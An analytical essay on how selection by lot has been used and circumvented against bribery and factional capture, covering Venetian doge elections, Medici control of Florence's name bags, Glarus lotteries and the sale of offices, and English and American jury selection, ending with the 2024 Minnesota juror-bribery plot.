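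This trade-off seems to make more sense as a defence against a dominant faction than against secret bribery. A faction's members need no bribes and have no reason to hide, whereas it is hard to imagine anyone quietly buying 241 nobles, let alone 370. Venice had reason to worry about factions, because its old and new noble houses often fought over the dogeship, and the old houses often voted as a bloc in the Great Council.

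The 18.5% also depends heavily on the model's assumption that honest members agree to a proportional split when neither side has seven votes. Colleges of this kind account for all but 0.4 percentage points of the figure. Honest nobles who suspected bribery might have refused to split, and either side could hold up the election indefinitely, though no election ever stalled.

Mowbray and Gollmann consider these forced negotiations a benefit when the minority is honest. With 480 voters, a faction of 138 is more likely than not to get a college in which the majority has to bargain with it. But a candidate with fewer than 21 supporters can never win, because he cannot have a majority of the forty-one.

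They also consider what happens if a new doge divides a fixed reward among his supporters. Under majority rule, the best faction to join has just over half the votes, since more members would only reduce each share. With a random ballot, the smallest factions offer the best return. Under the Venetian procedure, the best size is 357 out of 480, about three-quarters of the electorate, so nobles who wanted a share of the reward had a reason to build broad coalitions.

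Three of the ten rounds were unnecessary for any of this. The authors designed a seven-round version, alternating colleges of nine and forty-five, that changes the chance of victory for a faction of any size by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They suspect that the complexity was "security theatre", a long public ritual in which the nobles showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner. Bers gave a similar explanation of the Athenian jury draw.

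### Supermajorities and the figure of 25

Molinari separates the effect of the lot from the effect of the high voting thresholds. Her model has one draw and one vote. An assembly of n people contains a minority of m, a draw picks a college of c, and a candidate needs t votes. If neither side reaches t, a faction with x seats wins with probability x/c. The minority's overall chance w is then

w = Σ p(x) × x/c, for x from c − t + 1 to t − 1, plus Σ p(x), for x from t to c

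where p(x) is the hypergeometric chance that the minority gets x seats.

She proves that w rises with the threshold and reaches its maximum, the minority's share of the assembly, under unanimity. Suppose a briber controls 30% of a large assembly and the college has nine members. His chance of winning is 9.9% if a simple majority decides, 22.4% if seven votes are needed, and 30% if the college must be unanimous. A higher threshold makes it harder for him to win outright, but also harder for the honest majority to win without him. He gains more from the second effect than he loses from the first, because he is much more likely to have three or four of the nine seats than six or seven.

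A high threshold without a lottery also makes a few bribes very valuable. If the whole assembly votes and a candidate needs four-fifths, a faction with 19% has no influence, while one with 21% can block the result and bargain. Simple majority voting has a similar jump in influence at one half. Drawing lots makes influence rise more gradually with votes, which Molinari suggests may make bribery less tempting. By Mowbray and Gollmann's formula, a briber with about half of 480 votes would raise his candidate's chance of winning by only a third of a percentage point with one more vote, whereas under majority rule the 241st vote would turn a tie into certain victory.

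That argument is strongest when a briber can buy close to a majority. Someone who can afford only fifty nobles would get nothing in a majority vote, but the draw gives him a small chance of a large reward.

The winner needed 25 of the 41 votes, a rule that Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, connect to a theorem published by the economists Caplin and Nalebuff in 1988. Majority voting among several candidates can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a sufficiently large supermajority rules out such cycles if voters' preferences are not too polarised. The share needed depends on how many independent issues divide the voters but never has to exceed 64%. Venice required 61%, which Coggins and Perali find agrees with the formula. If the theorem's conditions hold, no other noble could have won 25 votes in a straight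 contest with the chosen doge, so a losing faction would have had little to gain from reopening the question.

The theorem assumes a large number of voters, however, and forty-one is not many. No one in 1268 could have known the theorem, either. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that Venice traditionally recognised twenty-four founding families, so a candidate with votes from 25 different families must have had at least one supporter from outside that group. A drawback of requiring 25 votes was that any 17 electors could block a candidate. In the college of eleven, three could block a name.

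### Attacks on the draw and the vote

Mowbray and Gollmann think the procedure was easiest to attack through the person who drew the lots. In their account, an appointed noble drew them at first. In 1328 the city gave the job to a boy, the *balotino*, presumably because a noble might cheat. On election day the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed at St Mark's Basilica, then took the first boy he saw. Because everyone knew the time and place, a faction could have trained a boy to draw in its favour and had him wait there. Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that several nobles should have chosen the meeting place together at the last minute.

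The child with the hat in 1268 is hard to reconcile with da Mosto's date of 1328. Da Mosto also dates the minimum age of thirty and the requirement of 25 votes to 1328, but the chronicler describes both as already in use in 1268. Perhaps the law of 1328 mostly confirmed what the Venetians were already doing.

Electors could also manipulate the final vote without bribery. Francesco Foscari, an outsider in the election of 1423, had 17 votes in the ninth ballot and won with 26 in the tenth. Rivals claimed that his supporters had spent the earlier ballots voting for a man nobody wanted, which frightened others into backing Foscari, and had then suddenly switched to him. At that time the electors probably still voted on the candidates one after another. The Venetians later had them vote on all the candidates at once, each elector approving as many as he liked, which removed most of the reason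 to vote insincerely.

In 1538 the Council of Ten added a check at the end of the procedure by requiring a majority of the Great Council to approve each of the forty-one electors. This protected the nobles against a college packed by one faction, but it also made every council member's vote worth soliciting.

Two elections in the 1670s show the limits of these precautions. Nicolò Sagredo won in February 1675 after a very short final round. Florio, in *«Ai piedi di Sua Serenità»*, reports that Venetians had regarded his victory as certain for several days, and quotes an observer from Vicenza who wrote that Sagredo's devoted supporters had procured his election. This doesn't prove that they had rigged the draws, since a popular candidate's faction could win seven of the first nine places honestly, and after that anyone could predict the result. The evidence is clearer for the following year,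 when the Great Council refused to confirm the choice of Giovanni Sagredo because of fraud in the election.

### The trade in votes

Most vote-trading in Venice took place before anyone drew a ball. Venetians called it *broglio*, also their name for the daily gathering on Piazza San Marco where powerful nobles courted poorer ones. *The language of the "Broglio" between official discourse and informal practices* (Harivel, 2017) explains that the word covered asking for votes, exchanging them and even thanking one's electors. The law forbade campaigning and told nobles to vote for the worthiest man, not for a relative, client or friend. Nobles still needed to find out who wanted what, so they developed an informal language for asking.

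The historian Robert Finlay reconstructed Venetian politics largely from the diary that the noble Marin Sanudo kept from 1496 to 1533. Peter Burke, reviewing Finlay's book in the London Review of Books, describes a group of poor nobles nicknamed the "Switzers" because they sold their votes as Swiss mercenaries sold their services. In the council chamber, their leaders tipped their hats to show whom they wanted to win and tugged their beards to show whom they wanted to lose. Donald Queller found similar abuses in the archives, including nobles who slipped into a second queue to vote twice.

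Felix Gilbert objected, in The New York Review of Books, that Queller's evidence consists largely of punishments. A long record of fines for electoral fraud shows that nobles cheated, but also that other nobles caught them and cared enough to punish them.

These stories mostly concern the Great Council's elections to ordinary posts, on which many poor nobles depended for a living. Molinari, writing about the doge alone, says that serious scandals were rare and came mainly in the years of decline. The more likely reason for the difference is that the Great Council filled minor posts constantly, so nobles could trade favours repeatedly, whereas a dogeship fell vacant only about once every seven years. The lots and the boarded windows may also have helped, but the other elections used lots too. From 1273 the Venetians also chose magistrates through nine electors drawn by lot, with six votes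 needed to win.

Broglio resembled advance bribery but cost less. A rich noble did not need to pay hundreds of people for one election if he had spent years helping them get jobs. Whoever was chosen by lot from among them would already owe him something. Sequestering the electors could not remove that obligation, and a man who voted for his patron out of gratitude may not have considered himself corrupt.

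### Did the procedure keep Venice stable?

All three mathematical studies suggest that the rules contributed to the republic's long life, and Molinari adds that they could have kept it from becoming a hereditary monarchy. But family succession had stopped well before 1268. Seven of the 43 doges before that year came from the previous doge's family, six of them sons succeeding their fathers, but none of these successions took place after co-rulers were abolished in the mid-eleventh century. After 1268, a doge succeeded a relative only twice in 75 elections, both times a brother. The draws therefore did not end family succession, though they may have helped to stop it from returning.

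Venice also gave its doges little power to abuse. According to Da Mosto, a doge could not leave the city without permission, accept gifts, open official letters without his councillors or speak privately with ambassadors. Each new doge swore to obey a list of restrictions, which a special committee revised whenever a doge died. From 1501, inquisitors also investigated whether the dead doge had kept his oath. A doge could still propose laws in any council and argue for them, so an able one had real influence. Marin Faliero, the one doge who rebelled against the restrictions, had been elected through the full ten rounds.

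Age also limited the danger, since the average doge between 1400 and 1600 was 72 when he took office. Doges elected under the 1268 rules served for just under seven years on average, while their predecessors averaged more than eleven. For other offices the Venetians relied on rotation, and according to the University of Oxford's *The Proud Oxymorons of Venice's Parliamentary Culture*, the more powerful posts had shorter terms.

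The comparison with Genoa, another maritime republic, also suggests that Venice's success did not depend on its rules alone. Molinari cites research that attributes Genoa's repeated crises to rigid clans that could not cooperate. She warns that a rule forcing such hostile clans to negotiate can lead to civil war. On this view, the Venetian thresholds worked because the nobles were already willing to compromise. They had a strong reason to compromise because about two thousand men held all political power in a city of over a hundred thousand people and wanted to keep everyone else out.

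The procedure probably made it harder for any one family to capture the office, but it did much less to stop a group of families from keeping it. The 75 doges shared 44 surnames, whereas an even draw among the 206 noble families of the late thirteenth century would have produced about 63. Some concentration would have occurred without manipulation, because large families had more candidates and a doge had to pay state expenses from his own pocket. Still, more than a third of the doges came from thirteen of the founding families. In 1297, the Great Council made it harder for new families to join. From then until 1797, 532 families sat in it, but 70 of the 75 doges came from families that already held a seat in 1297.

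## Florence and Glarus: who controls the list of names

The Florentines first voted on who was fit to govern, then drew their governors by lot from the approved names. Venice did the reverse, drawing electors by lot who then voted for a doge. Florence adopted its system in 1328, after the death of a duke left its citizens free to choose their own government again. The chronicler Giovanni Villani, whom Caserta and colleagues quote, wrote that they wanted to rid the city of its factions. From 1434 a single faction dominated Florence for sixty years, although officials still drew names from bags for most of that time.

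### The scrutiny and the bags

Florence filled the three highest bodies of its republic by lot. Eight priors and a standard-bearer of justice formed the Signoria, which governed for two months at a time. Two councils advised it, one of twelve men who served for three months and one of sixteen who served for four. This turnover opened 150 places a year.

To become eligible, a citizen had to pass a vetting vote called the scrutiny, which the city tried to hold every five years. Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, describe how neighbourhoods and guilds put forward lists of names for a commission to vote on. The 37 men then in office sat on the commission and picked its other 80 members, so the sitting government had a large say in who could succeed it.

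Officials put slips with the approved names into leather bags, sorted by office, quarter of the city and group of guilds. Some bags from 1431 survive, painted with the arms of the quarters. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows them beside name slips still rolled and tied for the draw. Between draws the bags stayed locked in the sacristy of Santa Croce. On the day of a draw, officials carried the chest of bags to the government palace and opened it in front of the men in office, and a notary pulled out slips until he had filled every post.

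A man whose name was drawn was "seen", but he was "seated" only if he passed another check. He could not serve if he owed taxes, was away from the city, or was under thirty (forty for the standard-bearer of justice). After a term he had to wait a year before holding the same office again, and his relatives had to wait eight months. Rejections were common. Brown University's *RDRAW Codes for the Tre Maggiori and Guild Elections* lists 33,150 successful draws for the three bodies, compared with 19,109 rejections because the man was too young and 13,813 because he had died.

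Klapisch-Zuber (2004), in *Les acteurs politiques de la Florence communale (1350-1430)*, estimates that 600 to 2,000 men were eligible for these bodies at any one time between 1382 and 1433. The law excluded the old magnate families, suspected supporters of the emperor's party, and the wage workers whom the guilds controlled. Eligible men had a good chance of governing. With 150 places a year, a man in a pool of 600 could expect a turn about every four years, and a man in a pool of 2,000 about every thirteen.

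Old scrutinies remained valid after a new one. The notary began with the oldest bags, and officials sometimes merged old bags with new. A faction that dominated one scrutiny therefore had to wait while officials drew names that its rivals had approved years earlier.

### How the Medici kept the draw and controlled the result

When wars emptied the treasury in the 1420s, Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a banking family, lent the city at least three times as much as the next largest lender. In September 1433, a Signoria that included friends of the rival Albizzi family banished him. A year later, the lot produced a Signoria that included friends of the Medici. This Signoria summoned an assembly of citizens, which approved a special commission. The commission recalled Cosimo the day after its first meeting, then exiled Rinaldo degli Albizzi and some of his followers.

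The new regime held a fresh scrutiny and filled entirely new bags, removing the protection the old names had given. The *accoppiatori*, the officials who sorted approved names into the bags, now mattered more than the notary who drew them. For the highest posts, they could put in only a few trusted men from among those approved. The other approved citizens kept the honour of having passed, and the notary could draw honestly in front of witnesses, because any name he drew would suit the Medici. The question of who compiles the list also arose with the Italian judicial reform of 2026, under which Parliament would have drawn up one of the lists.

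The regime probably skipped the draw in some years. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* notes that the registers lack the Signoria draws of October 1433 and October 1434, and suggests that officials filled those posts "by hand", in effect by appointment. If so, both Cosimo's enemies, in 1433, and his friends, in 1434, bypassed the draw.

The other methods also predated the Medici. *Accoppiatori* had preselected candidates for some draws in the 1340s. From about 1387 the city also filled half of the major guilds' places among the priors by drawing from a small bag, the *borsellino*, which held the names of men the rulers trusted. The registers show that it took fewer draws to fill a seat from this bag than from the general one, presumably because nobody put in the names of men who were ineligible because of their age or debts.

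Some arithmetic shows why the list mattered so much. Suppose each of the nine members of the Signoria is drawn from a large pool in which a faction has a given share of the names.

| Faction's share of the names | Majority in one draw | Majority in all six draws of a year | Majority in at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26.7% | 0.04% | 84.4% |
| 60% | 73.3% | 15.6% | over 99.9% |
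| 80% | 98.0% | 88.8% | over 99.9% |

Two-month terms are a strong defence against a faction with 40% of the names, which has almost no chance of holding a majority all year, but they do little against a faction with 80%. The danger of frequent draws, shown in the last column, is that the smaller faction will probably get at least one friendly Signoria within the year. That is harmless if the next draw can undo the damage, but in 1434 a friendly Signoria started the process that replaced the list.

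### What the registers show

Nicolai Rubinstein's history of Medici government (1966) is the standard account of these controls, and John Najemy's study of Florentine elections (1982) covers the century before them. Belloc and colleagues tested the historians' account using 34,546 recorded draws from 1393 to 1479. For each family, they asked whether its members' names came up unusually often or rarely.

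Between 1393 and 1426, three families with a known allegiance came up too often, one friendly to the Medici and two hostile, and one Medici ally came up too rarely. From 1427, every over-represented family with a known allegiance was on the Medici side, and after 1457 every under-represented one was an opponent. Among hundreds of surnames, some will always come up too often or too rarely by chance, but chance would not explain this split by party.

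The test cannot distinguish a rigged draw from an honest draw out of a packed bag. It also counts exiles among the losers, and its middle period starts seven years before Cosimo's return. But another pattern in the registers suggests that the bags were packed. In the first decades of the fifteenth century, the notary drew the names of more and more dead men, a sign that he was working through old lists. Under the Medici, the number of dead men's names fell sharply and the number of under-age men's names rose. Rubinstein attributes this to the regime padding the bags with the names of young men who could not yet serve, to signal that they might one day belong to the elite.

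The Medici takeover of Florence did not show up in the turnover of seats. Caserta and colleagues credit selection by lot with restraining factions in the city, but their account leaves out the Medici. Their claim fits the years from 1393 to 1426 well enough, when 387 families shared the seats and the most successful, the Ridolfi, held only 1.6%. Under the Medici, seats were if anything spread more widely. Between 1427 and 1456, about a fifth of them went to 145 families that had held none in the earlier period. Many of these newcomers were rich taxpayers who wanted a share in government, and Cosimo, who seldom held office himself, gained supporters by letting them in.

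Officeholders also began to get richer. Before the Medici, each extra term went with a rise of about one percentile in a man's rank by property. That link disappeared when Belloc and colleagues used only the variation that came from the luck of the draw, which suggests that office itself then brought little profit. The rise per term was nearly three percentiles by 1457 and about four and a half by 1480. The republic also began to pay Medici supporters higher interest on their loans than other citizens. Belloc and colleagues estimate that if a third of the later link reflects such favours, the regime diverted between 2.75% and 10.6% of direct taxes. These figures are rough, because the only measure of wealth available for all three dates is real estate, and a man could hide a cash bribe from the tax assessors, but these limits less easily explain the change over time.

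After expelling the Medici in 1494, the Florentines created a Great Council of more than 3,000 men instead of restoring honest draws. The council suspended the draws the next year and chose officeholders through electors. A man could sit in the council if he or a close relative had ever been drawn for one of the three highest bodies, even if the name had then been rejected.

### Eight balls in Glarus

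In the Swiss canton of Glarus, citizens met once a year in an open assembly, the Landsgemeinde, and elected their officials by show of hands. Candidates bought votes with banquets, drink, gifts and promises. Aurèle Dupuis traces the canton's response, partly from its archives, in a chapter of Chollet and Fontaine's *Expériences du tirage au sort en Suisse et en Europe* (2017). Glarus banned vote-buying in 1540, but somebody wrote beside the text that the ban counted for less than nothing. The canton added fines in 1581 and later an oath. Eventually it set a price for each office, which the winner paid partly to the treasury and partly to the voters.

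The Protestants of Glarus introduced the lot in 1640 and the Catholics in 1649. For each post the assembly elected eight candidates, four from the middle of the canton and two each from the north and south. The eight stood in the ring, and a child handed each of them a ball wrapped in black. Seven of the balls were silver, and the man with the gold one got the post. In 1675 the Protestant council ordered eight identical round boxes for the balls, so that citizens would have no cause for suspicion.

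A candidate who bought his way onto the shortlist now got a one in eight chance instead of the office. If a post was worth 800 florins to him, he could reasonably spend up to 800 to win it outright, but only 100 for a place among the eight. The lot seems to have been meant to reduce this spending. The man who proposed it was the richest citizen in the canton, and a chronicle of 1714 describes a wealthy man who had ruined himself buying votes. The Swiss National Museum's *People's assemblies in Switzerland and their contribution to direct democracy* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that rural cantons sometimes used lots to prevent the buying of office. Dupuis thinks the main aim in Glarus was to save rich families money, and the canton did go on charging for offices.

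Bribery probably did move to the shortlist, since Dupuis writes that candidates still bought most of the votes in advance. Some bribes also went to rival candidates. In 1764 the Protestant assembly ordered candidates to stop exchanging balls and to keep the one they received, on pain of losing their honour and office. *Political Lottery in Switzerland*, which summarises an article by Lukas Leuzinger, takes this as a sign that candidates had begun to buy off their rivals instead of the whole community. The rule doesn't mention money, but swapping balls still hidden in their boxes would change nobody's chances. A swap made sense only if someone knew which ball he had, because he had looked or the draw was rigged.

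The draw raised other suspicions. Johann Zwicky won the post of deputy head of the canton by lot five times in a row and held it for thirty years. With three candidates each time, a given man would win five honest draws in a row only once in 243 attempts. This does not prove cheating, because historians naturally notice the luckiest man in two centuries of draws. A former cantonal archivist nevertheless wrote ironically of the lot's miraculous accidents.

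Glarus never used the lot to choose its highest official, the Landammann, but later writers have sometimes exaggerated how boldly it used the lot. A 1999 book by Lyn Carson and Brian Martin, quoted by Dupuis, says that parts of Switzerland chose mayors at random from 1640 to 1837. The neighbouring canton of Schwyz chose its Landammann by lot from 1692, but gave this up after a few draws. In 1718 Schwyz banned the lot outright and set a bounty of a hundred ducats on anyone who proposed it again.

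### Butter churns and the resale of offices

In 1791 the Protestants of Glarus removed the shortlist, which Florence never did. For several posts, including those of chancellor and messenger, they drew from all citizens aged sixteen or over, whether or not a man had asked to serve. Two years later they added the bailiffs who governed the subject territories of Werdenberg and Mendrisio. Officials put the names in one rotating drum, probably a butter churn, and an equal number of tickets in another. Eight tickets carried numbers and the rest were blank. Two magistrates drew a name and a ticket together until eight men had numbers, and a second draw chose among the eight. The first session took three days.

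With about 5,000 men in the draw, nobody could pack the list or afford to bribe everyone on it. But a poor winner could not afford to take office. The bailiff of Werdenberg had to pay about 5,500 florins on appointment, equal to 25,000 days' work at the average wage. Most of it went to the voters, at one florin each. They received their florin whoever won, so it was no longer a bribe in the ordinary sense.

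Winners therefore sold their posts. Heinrich Ries, a farmer from near Linthal, drew the Werdenberg post and sold it to a magistrate, Johann Heinrich Freitag. At the first draw in 1791, the new chancellor sold his post for 4,000 florins, about 18,000 days' wages, and the envoy to an Italian bailiwick sold his for 1,500. The French traveller Raoul Rochette, who watched a draw in 1820, heard that one winner was a poor herdsman still in the mountains with his animals. He wrote that by evening a little gold had passed to the poor and the offices were back in the hands "worthy" of keeping them.

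These sales are better documented than the trade in balls because Dupuis cites names and prices, though only for a handful of cases. Someone who bought a post after the draw had to deal with only one man and knew exactly what he was getting. He presumably recovered the money from the post's revenues. For a bailiff, those revenues came from the people of a subject territory, who were excluded from the draw.

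The same families governed Glarus before and after it adopted the lot. Most cantonal posts were for life, a committee could reject a winner, and the entry fees kept poor men out. The historians Jon Mathieu and Hans Rudolf Stauffacher concluded that the lot even reduced competition among the leading families and drew them closer together. When Glarus adopted a more democratic constitution in 1836, it abolished the lot along with life tenure and the sale of offices.

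## Trial juries: random selection and the bribing of jurors

For centuries, English sheriffs controlled who could sit on a jury, much as the *accoppiatori* controlled whose names went into the bags in Florence. A court that needed a jury sent the sheriff a writ, and he summoned whom he pleased. *Methods of Jury Selection* (1930), a survey in the American Political Science Review, describes how easily he could pack a jury with men who favoured one side. He could also sell exemptions. In the *Juries Act 1584*, Parliament complained that sheriffs let the ablest freeholders stay at home "for Reward" and summoned poorer men instead.

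Parliament first tried to control the list of potential jurors. A statute of the 1690s, reproduced by British History Online, required constables to name the qualified men of their districts every year and fined a sheriff £5 for summoning anyone else. But a sheriff could still pick twelve friends from a long list, so in 1730 Parliament replaced the separate jury for each case with a single panel of 48 to 72 men for the whole court session, from which the court drew twelve by lot for each trial.

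The Irish Parliament adopted the method five years later in its *Act for better regulating of Juries* (1735), which opens by condemning the "corrupting of juries". Under the Act, the clerk had every name written on a slip of the same size, rolled the slips up the same way and put them in a box or glass. An "indifferent person" then drew them in open court until twelve men had answered and survived any challenge from the parties. After the verdict, their slips went back in the box.

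The English statute also barred jurors from serving again within two years in most counties, or four in Yorkshire, a rule that a follow-up law, catalogued as the *Juries Act 1730*, restates. According to the Friends of Devon's Archives (FODA), the 1730 law also opened jury service to men who held long leases, whereas earlier law had required jurors to own land.

### What the ballot left to the sheriff

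The sheriff still chose the 48 to 72 men. *Jury Selection in Victorian England*, by the legal historian Conor Hanly (2021), shows how much freedom this gave the sheriff even after Parliament rewrote the rules in 1825. An undersheriff of Lancashire told a parliamentary committee that he used only about half the names in the jurors' book because he disapproved of the rest, especially publicans. In Hertfordshire, jurors usually came from three or four parishes. Neither practice had any basis in law, though the motives seem to have been snobbery and convenience, not bribery.

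Any party to a case could inspect the sheriff's list for seven days before the session. The list had 48 to 72 names for twelve seats, so a briber who paid before the draw had to pay only four to six men for each seat he could expect to win. An Athenian briber had to pay about twelve men per seat, without such a convenient list.

Most of the bribes Hanly records came from people who paid officials to avoid jury service. One London summoning officer testified that he had made his living by summoning too many jurors and charging at least two shillings and sixpence to let a man off. Charles Mayhew, a clerk in the City of London, sold protection by annual subscription. For a guinea a year, he sent someone to court to say that the juror had gone abroad, and if the court fined the man anyway, Mayhew swore a false affidavit. He earned £400 to £500 a year, which implies roughly 380 to 475 subscribers.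 These bribes removed people who could pay from the jury pool and left the others to serve more often, though they did not necessarily change any verdict.

A litigant could also avoid the draw by asking for a special jury. The clerk named 48 men, each side struck out 12, and the court summoned the remaining 24. This may have helped someone who feared a biased sheriff, but it gave the clerk the sheriff's old power to choose jurors. Special jurors received a guinea a case, so some made a trade of serving and had reason to please whoever picked them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a book about the packing of special juries, *The Elements of the Art of Packing*, which finally went on sale in 1821. Oldham, a historian of the special jury, traces the 1730 statute's influence in America, where several states still allow juries to be struck this way.

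The drawing of jurors was sometimes open to suspicion. *Methods of Jury Selection* cites an 1851 Wisconsin case which held that the common law allowed a clerk to use slips of two colours and hold them in one hand while he drew with the other.

### From key men to the jury wheel

American federal courts could produce narrow jury lists even without corrupt officials. In the 1920s the federal court in Philadelphia collected names of potential jurors from congressmen, bank presidents, manufacturers, clergymen and factory superintendents. Other courts asked similar "key men", such as, according to Time, the head of the local Kiwanis club or Chamber of Commerce. Judges liked the educated juries this produced. But key men mostly recommended people like themselves, so the lists consisted mainly of white, fairly prosperous people and left out many manual workers and Black Southerners.

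Congress ended the practice with the Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968, which required every federal district to adopt a written plan for drawing jurors at random from a fair cross section of the community, normally starting from voter lists. Congress was mainly trying to stop discrimination, and bribery played little part in the debate. But the reform also stopped people from recommending friends as jurors, a power that a corrupt court official or a well-connected litigant could have used.

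### Where chance ends in a modern court

A federal court today starts jury selection with a source list, usually the voter rolls and in many districts driving-licence records as well. A computer draws names from it into a "master jury wheel", named after the revolving boxes that once held paper slips. The clerk sends these people a questionnaire and removes anyone who is under 18, is not a citizen or fails another fixed test. When a judge needs jurors, the computer draws again and the clerk summons the people picked.

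Officials have little discretion up to this point. The U.S. Code requires each district to write procedures that ensure random selection, but the public has to trust the software. *A note from Tom Munsterman* describes a county where, in 2001, the program drew names only from the top quarter of the master list. The list was sorted by postcode, so the error excluded the areas where most of the county's Black residents lived. The error was apparently an accident, but a dishonest programmer could have done the same thing on purpose, and the names would have looked just as random to anyone who saw only the summonses.

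Excusals bring human choice back into jury selection, because a clerk or judge decides whether to release people who say that serving would cause them hardship. This probably matters more for the quality of the jury than for bribery, although someone who hopes to sell a vote is unlikely to ask to be excused.

The remaining people go to a courtroom, where another draw decides who is questioned first. The judge removes anyone who is clearly biased or has a connection with the case. Each side can then use peremptory challenges to remove some jurors without giving a reason. In an ordinary federal felony trial, the defence has ten of these challenges and the prosecution has six. Since 1986 the Supreme Court has forbidden prosecutors to use them to remove jurors because of race, but a lawyer can usually offer some other reason.

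A peremptory challenge lets a lawyer remove a juror but not choose the replacement, who comes from the same draw. That makes it much weaker than the sheriff's old power to choose jurors, unless one side can make unlimited challenges. The Victorian Crown could remove jurors almost without limit. Hanly explains that prosecutors could tell any juror to "stand by" and had to give a reason only if they ran out of names.

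England has since reduced the parties' role in choosing jurors. The historian E. P. Thompson records in his London Review of Books essay *Subduing the jury* that Parliament cut the defence's peremptory challenges from twenty to seven in 1948 and to three in 1977. It abolished them in 1988. Thompson was more worried about the police, who could check summoned jurors' names against their records and might privately pass what they found to the prosecution.

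### Protecting jurors after the draw

Once a jury is sitting, a briber knows whom to pay. An Athenian juror was exposed to bribery for one day. The U.S. Code (2009) limits federal jurors to thirty days of service in any two years, except when a trial runs longer, as trials of rich defendants in complicated fraud cases often do.

A judge can withhold jurors' names from the public, or even from the parties, and order the parties to refer to jurors by number. American courts began to use fully anonymous juries in 1977, at the trial of the New York drug dealer Nicky Barnes. The practice can hurt the defendant, because jurors may conclude that he is dangerous, and his lawyers have less information when they question prospective jurors. It also doesn't protect against a juror who wants to be bribed. In 1987 an anonymous jury acquitted John Gotti, the head of the Gambino crime family. One juror,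 George Pape, had let Gotti's associates know that his vote was for sale, and they paid him $60,000.

Judges can also sequester a jury, which means housing its members in a hotel and controlling their contacts, much as Venice isolated the electors of its doge. This is expensive and hard on the jurors, so judges seldom do it for a whole trial. More often they tell jurors to report any approach and rely on the criminal law. A federal juror who takes a bribe and the person who pays it each face up to fifteen years in prison.

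### How unanimity helps a briber

Suppose that 5% of the people in a large pool would take a bribe. The chance that a jury of twelve includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

If the jury must be unanimous, one bribed juror can prevent a conviction, but an acquittal requires all twelve to agree. The chance of drawing twelve jurors who would take a bribe is about one in four quadrillion, so a briber seeking an acquittal would have to hope that his juror could persuade the honest ones.

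Under a majority rule, the briber needs more people to block a conviction:

| Rule for a conviction | Bribe-takers needed to block it | Chance of drawing them if 5% of the pool would take a bribe | If 20% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 1 | 46.0% | 93.1% |
| 10 of 12 | 3 | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| 7 of 12 | 6 | 0.001% | 1.9% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 30.2% | 79.0% |

England allowed majority verdicts of ten to two in 1967, and the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, defended the change partly as a protection against the bribery and intimidation of jurors. The table seems to support his argument, at least if few people would take a bribe. But the rule also lets a jury convict despite the honest doubts of two members. The US Supreme Court has required unanimity for serious crimes in every state since 2020.

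The last row is relevant to a proposal in England to cut some juries from twelve members to seven to reduce a backlog of cases. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, objected that nobody had modelled how this would affect justice. The effect on bribery alone is mixed, because a smaller jury is less likely to include someone who would take a bribe, but that juror would have fewer honest people to persuade.

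The 46% chance that a jury contains a bribe-taker overstates the danger for two reasons. First, a deadlock usually leads to a new trial with a new jury, and the chance that both juries contain a bribe-taker is only 21%. A briber may still find delay worth paying for, since witnesses may die or prosecutors lose patience. Second, he doesn't know which juror would accept. If he approaches them one by one, and half of those who refuse report him, he has only about a 10% chance of finding a taker before he is reported.

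Unanimity makes it easier for a briber to enforce the bargain with a juror. A modern defendant who has paid a juror and is then convicted by a unanimous jury knows at once that the juror broke the deal. In Athens, the secret ballot kept a briber from learning how any juror had voted.

### The gift bag in Minnesota

In April 2024 seven people connected with a small restaurant went on trial in Minneapolis, accused of stealing from a federal programme that paid for children's meals during the pandemic. The case arose from a much larger fraud centred on a charity called Feeding Our Future. The jurors' names were not public, but PBS reported that prosecutors, defence lawyers and the defendants had access to them.

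Three of the defendants, the brothers Abdiaziz and Said Farah and their associate Abdimajid Nur, joined a plot to bribe one juror. They picked Juror 52 because she was the youngest and, they believed, the only person of colour on the jury, according to the US tax agency's announcement *Five indicted in Feeding Our Future jury bribery scheme* (2024). They found her address and details of her family online, watched her house and bought a GPS tracker for her car. They also wrote instructions for her to vote not guilty on every count and persuade the other jurors to do the same, using a list of arguments that portrayed the prosecution as racist. They therefore wanted a full acquittal, although one juror could have deadlocked the jury on her own.

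Nur recruited Ladan Ali, who lived in Seattle, to deliver the money for a fee of $150,000. According to the agency's later notice, *Fifth juror bribery defendant pleads guilty* (2025), Ali falsely told Nur that she had met the juror in a bar and that the woman wanted $500,000, though the two had never spoken. The men raised $200,000 in cash. Ali kept $80,000 of it, put the rest in a gift bag and took it to the juror's home on the evening of 2 June, about six weeks into the trial. A third Farah brother, Abdulkarim, filmed the delivery from a car to prove it had taken place.

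Juror 52 was out, so Ali left the bag with the juror's father-in-law and promised more money for an acquittal. The juror called the police as soon as she got home and found the money. The next day Judge Nancy Brasel dismissed her from the jury, ordered the defendants to surrender their phones and had all seven detained. Abdiaziz Farah wiped his phone before handing it over. ASIS, a security industry association, quotes the judge as saying that only the lawyers and the seven defendants had the information needed to reach a juror. LawInc's *Jury Bribery Bombshell* (2024) reports that a second juror was also dismissed and the others were sequestered. The jury convicted five of the seven defendants.

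All five plotters later pleaded guilty to bribery. Abdiaziz Farah received ten years in July 2026, in addition to 28 for the fraud, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Feeding Our Future fraud*. Nur received five years on top of ten, and Abdulkarim Farah received 57 months. Said Farah, whom the original jury had acquitted, received six and a half years for the bribe, according to MPR News' *After fraud acquittal, Feeding Our Future defendant gets 6 1/2 year sentence* (2026). At his sentencing, Judge Eric Tostrud called Juror 52 a hero. Ali, the last to be sentenced, received four years in November 2026.

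The plot began only after the jury was sitting, so the random draw did nothing to stop it. It failed because the juror was honest. Even then, Ali's lawyer said prosecutors would not have known the details if Ali had not turned herself in, according to MPR News' *Final defendant sentenced in Feeding Our Future jury bribery plot* (2026).

### How common is juror bribery?

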